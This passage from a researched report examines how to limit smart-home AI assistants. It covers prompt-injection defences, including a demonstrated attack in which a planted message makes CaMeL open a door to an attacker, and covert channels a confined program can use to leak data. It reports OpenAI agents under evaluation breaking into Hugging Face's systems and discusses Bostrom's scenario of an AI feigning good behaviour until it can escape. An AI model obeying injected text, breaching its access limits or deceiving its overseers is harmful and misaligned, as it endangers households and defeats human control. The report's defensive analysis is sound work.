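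Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of simulated attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent has 80 tools, and the researchers extended it with attacks hidden in databases. AgentDojo has 74 tools for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The AgentDojo attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent, and the InjecAgent attacks succeeded between 7% and 80% of the time, depending on the type. None of the attacks in either collection succeeded against SEAgent.

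The researchers measured how much SEAgent's protections reduced accuracy on API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks with 52 tools, by counting how many of the agent's tool calls matched the correct ones. The unprotected agent got 72.97% right and SEAgent got 68.29%. The researchers call the difference modest, but on tasks that needed two tools, the score fell from 74% to 50%. It rose slightly on one-tool tasks and by 11 points on tasks with three or more.

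Much of that drop may come from SEAgent's memory module, which selects what the model keeps from earlier turns. In another version of the test, without the module, SEAgent scored 71% on two-tool tasks, against 79% for the unprotected agent. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. IsolateGPT, an older design that keeps each tool in a separate compartment, scored only 37% on two-tool tasks and wrongly flagged 18% of them as attacks.

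However, the researchers tested security and usefulness on different sets of tasks, so the results don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the rules would have blocked. For a household assistant, the rules could block many legitimate tasks. For example, if the calendar tool has moderate sensitivity, SEAgent's main rule forbids copying dates into it from a school e-mail. The owner could change the rule from "deny" to "ask", but would then have to answer a question each time.

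The perfect security score also depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected where they were wrong. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design, prevents outside text from adding steps to a task. According to Ji and colleagues, it divides the work between two language models. A "privileged" model receives only the user's request and plans which tools to use and in what order. A "quarantined" model then processes outside text, for instance to find a name or a date, but can't call tools. Sharma and Grossman add that CaMeL tracks which data came from untrusted sources.

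If someone asks what is on this week, the plan is to read the calendar and report the events. If an invitation contains an order to open the window, the order has no effect, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the invitation can't add one.

Planning before it reads outside text makes CaMeL less flexible. It cannot fully plan a request such as "do what the plumber asks in his e-mail" without first reading the e-mail. CaMeL suits requests in which the user names the steps and outside text only fills in details.

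An attacker can still change the data that CaMeL uses to carry out a plan. Ji and colleagues set up a simulated home whose owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added an instruction to the message to forget the earlier information and use a different ID. CaMeL followed its plan and gave the attacker access to the house.

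This was one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. It is also a hard case for any design, because the owner had told the assistant to trust an ID in a message. If SEAgent's labels marked the message as unfiltered external text, its main rule would have blocked both the attacker and the daughter.

### The Rule of Two and an open window

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a developer can apply on paper. Until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

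- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three should act only if a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them. Meta's travel assistant, for example, searches the web and has access to the user's private details, so it needs approval before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit.

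Now take an assistant that reads messages, sees the calendar and opens windows:

| Ability | A: untrustworthy input | B: sensitive or private | C: changes things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | Yes, strangers can write | Yes | No |
| Seeing the calendar | Yes, strangers can send invitations | Yes | No |
| Opening windows | No | Yes, a way into the house | Yes |

Because the assistant has all three properties, it must either lose the ability to open windows or get approval each time it opens one. Removing only the calendar or only the messages doesn't help, because the messages contain both private data and strangers' text, and strangers may still be able to send calendar invitations.

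The household could instead remove property A by letting the assistant read only messages and invitations from people the household trusts. Meta suggests this for an e-mail assistant. The protection is weaker in a home, where the attacker may be a former partner or someone who has taken over a friend's account.

Meta's rule applies to each session separately, which allows a less restrictive solution. The software could start a new session, without the earlier text, whenever someone asks to open a window. "Open the bedroom window" would then work without approval, but "Open the window if Anna writes that she's on her way" would still need it, because the assistant has to read a message first. The new session would also have to exclude any long-term memory, since an attacker could have planted something in that memory.

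If the assistant can also send replies, it has all three properties even without the window, and a stranger's message could make it forward private appointments. Replies would therefore need approval too, at least those to new recipients.

Meta does not present the rule as sufficient. The rule reduces the worst effects of prompt injection but doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. Meta also expects the rule to be difficult to apply to some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping for approval is disruptive.

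### Do people choose permissions well?

All of these designs depend on somebody making good decisions about access, and there is little evidence that users do. The small SmartThings survey from 2016 suggested that many do not, and the newer research doesn't settle this. Sharma and Grossman assume that users grant the correct permissions, and Ji and colleagues used a language model to play the user in one of their tests. Meta lists "a user blindly confirming a warning" among the ways its rule can fail, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

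A rough calculation shows why people might approve requests by habit. Suppose an assistant asks for permission 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and one of those requests results from an attack. A user who approves everything makes the right choice 99.99% of the time, while spending five seconds on each request would take about ten hours a year to catch one attack. Because approving without reading is reasonable on most days, an approval is weak evidence that anyone considered the risk.

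Designers can reduce permission prompts by letting users give a lasting answer. Claude offers "always allow" for Home Assistant tools, and SEAgent lets users always allow a particular path. A hurried answer then becomes a standing permission. AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them. A user who lets an agent move one appointment has to give it write access to that day, and the agent could later use that access to delete a different appointment.

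Revoking a permission can be harder than granting it. If a user has given AC4A access to both October and the whole of 2026, removing the October permission changes nothing, because the permission for the year still covers that month. The digital-rights group EFF advises people to check their AI tools for linked apps and MCP connections, which are easy to lose track of, and to revoke any they are no longer comfortable with. Permissions that expire after one use would avoid some of this work, but users would again face frequent permission requests.

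Software might choose permissions better than a tired user. Sharma and Grossman describe a system called Conseca, in which a language model writes a separate set of rules for each task. The model receives the user's request and other trusted information but no untrusted text such as web pages, so an attacker can't easily influence it. A conventional program then enforces the rules. The model can still misinterpret the request, and Sharma and Grossman consider what makes a good permission an open question.

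### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Sharma and Grossman state that access control can keep an agent's actions within its permissions, but even well-chosen permissions can't ensure that those actions are correct.

In one example from the AC4A paper, a user asks an agent to fit a meeting into the calendar, and the agent tries to make room by deleting an existing event. If the agent may only read the calendar and create events, AC4A blocks the deletion. If the user has also allowed changes to that day so that the agent can reschedule things, the deletion goes through. Permission rules would likewise let an assistant heat the living room when someone asked for the kitchen, if it has permission to control both.

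Permitted information can also reveal more than the user meant to share. An agent allowed to read only this week's appointments can work out some of next week's if an event is labeled "weekly".

Finer permissions would prevent some of these mistakes. AC4A lets a developer define deleting as a separate action from other changes, so that the agent could move appointments but not delete them. It could still move the wrong one. To prevent that, the user would have to specify which appointment to move and to what time, which is most of the planning the assistant was supposed to do.

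## Can access limits hold against a system that finds software flaws?

A Matter lock that rejects a speaker's command, or a permission system that blocks an agent's tool call, is effective only if the restricted system can't find a flaw in the enforcement layer and use it to get the same result another way. That was a safe assumption for the assistants of the 2010s. Their enforcement layers had flaws, as Fernandes and colleagues showed by adding their own PIN to a door lock, but a classifier that sorts requests into timers and music can't look for them. Language models can search code for flaws, and in 2026 they found a great many.

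### The confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can already stop the program from opening other files, but it is harder to stop it from passing the private data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

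The program could leak the data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file in its owner's directory or sending its owner a message. It could also use things that people don't usually think of as connections. For instance, the owner has to receive a bill for the program's use, so the program can encode a few digits of the data in the amount.

A confined program can leak data even if it only has permission to read a file. Some systems stop anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it. The confined program can open such a file to signal "one" and leave it closed to signal "zero", and its owner's program can read the signal by trying to write to the file. The confined program can even send data by changing how heavily it uses the computer, because another program on the same computer can measure the slowdown. Lampson pointed out that any slowdown is enough, however small,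 although the data may travel very slowly.

None of these channels would appear on a list of permissions. When people say that an assistant is "not connected" to the front door, they usually mean that nobody has linked the two accounts. The stronger claim, that nothing the assistant does can affect the lock, covers every possible channel, including the shared router, the phone with both apps, the makers' servers, any automation rules, and the people in the house. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

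Lampson still saw some hope for confinement. He considered total isolation, under which a program may not call any other program, sufficient but "quite impractical". A voice assistant under that rule could not switch on a lamp, for example. His alternative was to let the confined program call only programs that were also confined or that the customer trusted. A customer who could accept some leakage through channels such as the slowdown might limit how much data got through.

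The comparison with a household is limited because Lampson's hidden channels need an accomplice at the other end, studying the bill or timing the computer. A slow network won't open a lock. To open one, an assistant would need something that turns its signals into a command, such as an automation rule or a flaw in the lock's software.

### The flood of flaws in 2026

Public databases give each newly reported software flaw an identifier, called a CVE. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reported that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. In June, an international association of security teams was forecasting only about 66,000 for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

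Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws, attributes most of the growth to research with AI. Finders formally credited AI tools with far fewer flaws, 1,061 in the first half of the year, according to VulnCheck's count in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Part of the increase also comes from some organisations adding old flaws to their records. The change is easier to see in single products. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find 271 bugs, which it fixed in one version of the Firefox browser. A July update to Google's Chrome fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and Google had found 401 of the 433 itself, according to The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026).

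Attackers used only a small share of the flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the share at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Flaws that researchers found with AI were no exception, with 14 of the 1,061 exploited. But a small share of a much larger total can still be a larger number, and three separate counts of exploited flaws all rose:

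| Who counted | All of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 245 | 283 by autumn |
| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

The VulnCheck figures come from VulnCheck (2026) and CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026), the CISA figures from NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026), and the Google figures from Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). The counts differ because each organisation has its own standard of evidence. They may all be too low for 2026, since signs of an attack often appear months after it.

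### Slow repairs

A flaw is most dangerous after an attacker learns of it and before the owner installs a fix. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to install fixes rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

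Some attacks come much sooner than these medians might suggest. Clubic describes a controller for supermarket refrigerators. One flaw in it lets an attacker take full control with a single request and no password. VulnCheck recorded the first attempt to exploit the controller's flaws an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in a US database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the controller in March. French investigators had also found controllers of this make among the equipment that saboteurs broke into when they attacked refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets. A smart lock that its maker no longer supports would be exposed in much the same way.

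Finding flaws now takes little effort, but people still have to check and fix them. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from its flaw-hunting programme, Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become published CVEs by the time of VulnCheck's report. A security executive quoted by CNA says the speed of change is itself a source of failure, with companies installing emergency fixes within hours, often without full testing. Experts suspected that such fixes had contributed to several large outages that autumn, though the causes were still unclear.

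deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects the problem to shrink eventually. Once developers use these models while writing software, code should be harder to break into than ever. DeSouza, a Google executive whose company sells security services, nevertheless warns of a risky period before that happens.

### The Hugging Face break-in

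In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Business Times and other outlets reported. The incident shows that agents built on the most capable models can defeat the security measures of companies with expert staff. Nobody can now assume that such an agent cannot find a flaw in the layer that enforces its access limits.

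The incident doesn't show that a household assistant would do the same. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. It had prompted them to look for ways to attack and made them less likely to refuse such work. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. An assistant asked to warm the bedroom has a different goal, few tools and a few seconds to finish. It usually can't write and run its own programs.

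But those differences are in the instructions and tools, which can change. A general agent such as OpenClaw is closer to the test conditions than a kitchen speaker is if it runs on a family's computer with permission to execute commands and a connection to the house. It would still need a reason to attack something, such as hidden instructions from a stranger, which the model might refuse to follow.

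### A thousand attempts

Suppose that each attempt to get past an enforcement layer has a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

which grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A human burglar would probably give up long before the thousandth attempt, but software can keep going all night.

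Attempts are independent only if the result of one has no bearing on the next, and attempts to break software often aren't. If 0.1% is the chance that a lock has one particular flaw, and every attempt tests for that same flaw, then 1,000 attempts have the same 0.1% chance of success as one.

A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose that one lock in ten has a flaw, and that each attempt on a flawed lock has a 1% chance of finding it. A single attempt on a random lock again succeeds 0.1% of the time, but 1,000 attempts on it succeed with probability

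0.1 × (1 − 0.99^1000) ≈ 0.1

or 10%. The same success rate per attempt is therefore compatible with 0.1%, 10% or 63% over 1,000 attempts, and a test that reports only single attempts can't tell these apart. A capable attacker may do better than any of these figures, because it can learn from each error message and improve its next attempt. Shared software also affects how the harm spreads. If a million homes have the same flawed lock, whoever finds the flaw once can use it in all of them.

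Detection can help more than a stronger lock. Halving the chance per attempt, to 0.05%, would lower the independent result from 63% to 39%. Now suppose that the chance remains 0.1%, but that each failed attempt has a probability *d* of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. With *p* as the chance of success per attempt, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If the alarm catches only one failed attempt in 100, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 9%, even if the attacker would otherwise keep trying forever. If it catches one in ten, the chance is about 1%. These figures hold only if the alarm stops the attack, rather than just sending warnings that nobody acts on, as happened at Knight Capital.

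A repair makes later attempts less likely to succeed. If the lock's maker issues a fix after the hundredth attempt that cuts the chance of success to 0.001% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 10%, nearly all of it from the first hundred. For a household that never installs the fix, that chance remains 63%.

### Interlocks and separate hardware

All these figures are about getting past software. Some limits don't depend on software, or at least not on the software the attacker is trying to defeat.

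An interlock is a physical or independent electronic device that prevents a dangerous action whatever the software commands. A metal stop on a window frame can keep the window from opening more than ten centimetres, even if an assistant, a burglar or a faulty automation rule runs the motor. A thermal cut-out in a heater breaks the circuit when the heater gets too hot, regardless of any commands the heater receives.

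Leaving a device off the network is another option. A bolt that turns only with a key has no software to attack, so an assistant can affect it only through a person. A third is to put the safety function on separate hardware, such as a smoke alarm with its own sensor, battery and siren. This helps only if the hardware also runs different software and takes its own readings, because two controllers that run the same program have the same flaws, and an alarm that gets its readings from the heater's computer will be wrong whenever that computer is.

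Interlocks have narrower uses than permissions because each one prevents a specific danger that an engineer foresaw. The window stop, for example, does not make the oven safer. Interlocks also do little for privacy, because no mechanical part can check whether the right person is listening to a message.

### The Therac-25

The best evidence for interlocks comes from the Therac-25, a radiation machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays and whose manufacturer left some interlocks out. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how the machines, of which hospitals had only 11, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries.

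An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the manufacturer, relied more on software for the Therac-25 and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification.

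After the overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch and claimed that the machine was now 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible.

Investigators then found that the Therac-20 had the same software error that had killed patients in Tyler, Texas. The error had gone unnoticed in this older machine and had injured nobody. Leveson and Turner found that the machine's hardware interlocks had limited the consequences. Accidents seldom provide such a clear comparison, although the two machines also differed in other ways.

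In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safety. It insisted on an interlock for the turntable that put the right equipment in the beam's path. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, so it could work even if some bugs had not been found.

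Ed Miller, an FDA official, explained that two of the Therac-25's software errors caused harm only when an operator acted within a very short window of time, so thousands of hours of use had not revealed them. Unlike the Therac-25's software, a system that searches for flaws can deliberately create the conditions that an operator would meet only by chance, so rarity gives less protection against it. A probability that engineers estimate from normal use, such as AECL's one in 100 billion, no longer applies once a system is trying to cause the failure.

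### AI in power stations and water plants

Industrial operators have dealt with this problem for longer than households have. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment in places such as dams, factories and water plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

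The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system, which has no lasting connection back to the plant. For example, a model might use a generator's temperature and vibration readings to predict when the generator will need repair. If an attacker took control of the model, the operators might get bad advice, but the attacker would have no open route to the generator. The agencies recommend one-way transfer for data that goes to a company's business network.

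Where an AI system controls equipment, the agencies advise keeping a person involved and being able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They suggest deciding in advance how poor the AI system's results must be before the plant switches back. Staff also need to practise working without it so that they remember how to run the plant manually. The advice is voluntary, and the document doesn't report how many operators follow it.

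A household can't fully copy the one-way design, because a thermostat that only sends readings to the assistant can't be turned up by voice. But it can apply the principle to the few devices that could hurt someone. For example, a gas boiler could accept an assistant's requests for a warmer room while its flame sensor and temperature limit stayed on separate circuits that the assistant can't change.

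### Three positions on whether access limits are enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the most optimistic about access limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Progress in AI increases capability, but people decide how much power to hand over, and they can do so slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend established methods such as least privilege, monitoring and fail-safes, and they emphasise resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from unforeseen failures. On this view, a break-in is a reason to repair the system and limit the damage, not proof that control is impossible. Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and the Chrome figures are an example of defenders finding most of the flaws first.

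Security and safety engineers tend to make fewer predictions about AI. They argue for layered defences because every component will fail at some point, so no single failure should be enough to cause a disaster. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that engineers should design for the worst case and build protection against software errors into both the software and the system around it. This advice holds whether the software fails because of a typing mistake or because an AI system found a way in. She cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began in 1963 after the loss of the *Thresher* and bases its decisions on evidence that people can verify. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years, and in the next 54 years it lost none from the programme. The record is impressive, but submarines do not search for faults in their own safety systems, as an AI system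 might.

Layers of access limits multiply protection only if they fail independently. Three independent layers that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in a million times. But if a shared weakness, such as a stolen administrator password, defeats all three once in 1,000 times, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

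The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI system far more capable than any human. His argument against relying on containment resembles Lampson's doubt about listing every channel. Designers can block only the routes they think of, and a much more intelligent system may find others. Bostrom describes an automated search that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The search was not generally intelligent and had no intention of escaping, but it still used a channel the researchers had overlooked.

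Bostrom adds that containment also depends on people. A system that can talk to its guards may persuade one of them to let it out, but a system that can't communicate with anyone isn't much use. Good behaviour in tests may not show that a system is safe either, since a system that understood its position could behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. He regards containment as a useful temporary measure, but thinks safety would ultimately depend on the system's goals.

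The three positions are compatible for a system that can only set timers. They diverge over several questions of fact, including how far an AI system's abilities can exceed those of the people and tools overseeing it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people with good tools to keep up, while Bostrom assumes they can't. The events of 2026 support the optimists' view of the contest between attackers and defenders, because large software companies had early access to the strongest flaw-finding models. But those events are a poor test of Bostrom's case, in which the restricted system is the most capable one available and its overseers have nothing comparable that they can trust.

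Each round of searching leaves fewer flaws for the next attacker to find if developers remove them faster than they add them, as deSouza expects. But Leveson and Turner wrote that "there will always be another bug". According to Help Net Security, AI assistants now add to the difficulty by producing large numbers of short-lived programs whose flaws never reach any public database.

It also matters whether the system would try to escape its restrictions. An interlock works the same way whether or not the system tries, but Bostrom's conclusion depends on a system that persistently pursues a goal and treats the restriction as an obstacle. The OpenAI agents, which had been instructed to look for attacks, did pursue a goal past the limits of their test. That is some evidence that capable agents can behave this way, but much weaker evidence that they would do so during an ordinary task such as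 running a bath.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like the engineers, rely on people to keep the limits in place, and the historical record is discouraging. AECL left out some of its hardware interlocks at a time when other companies were deciding that such hardware was not worth the expense. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found that manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons were still often replacing hardware safety devices with software, and that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups.
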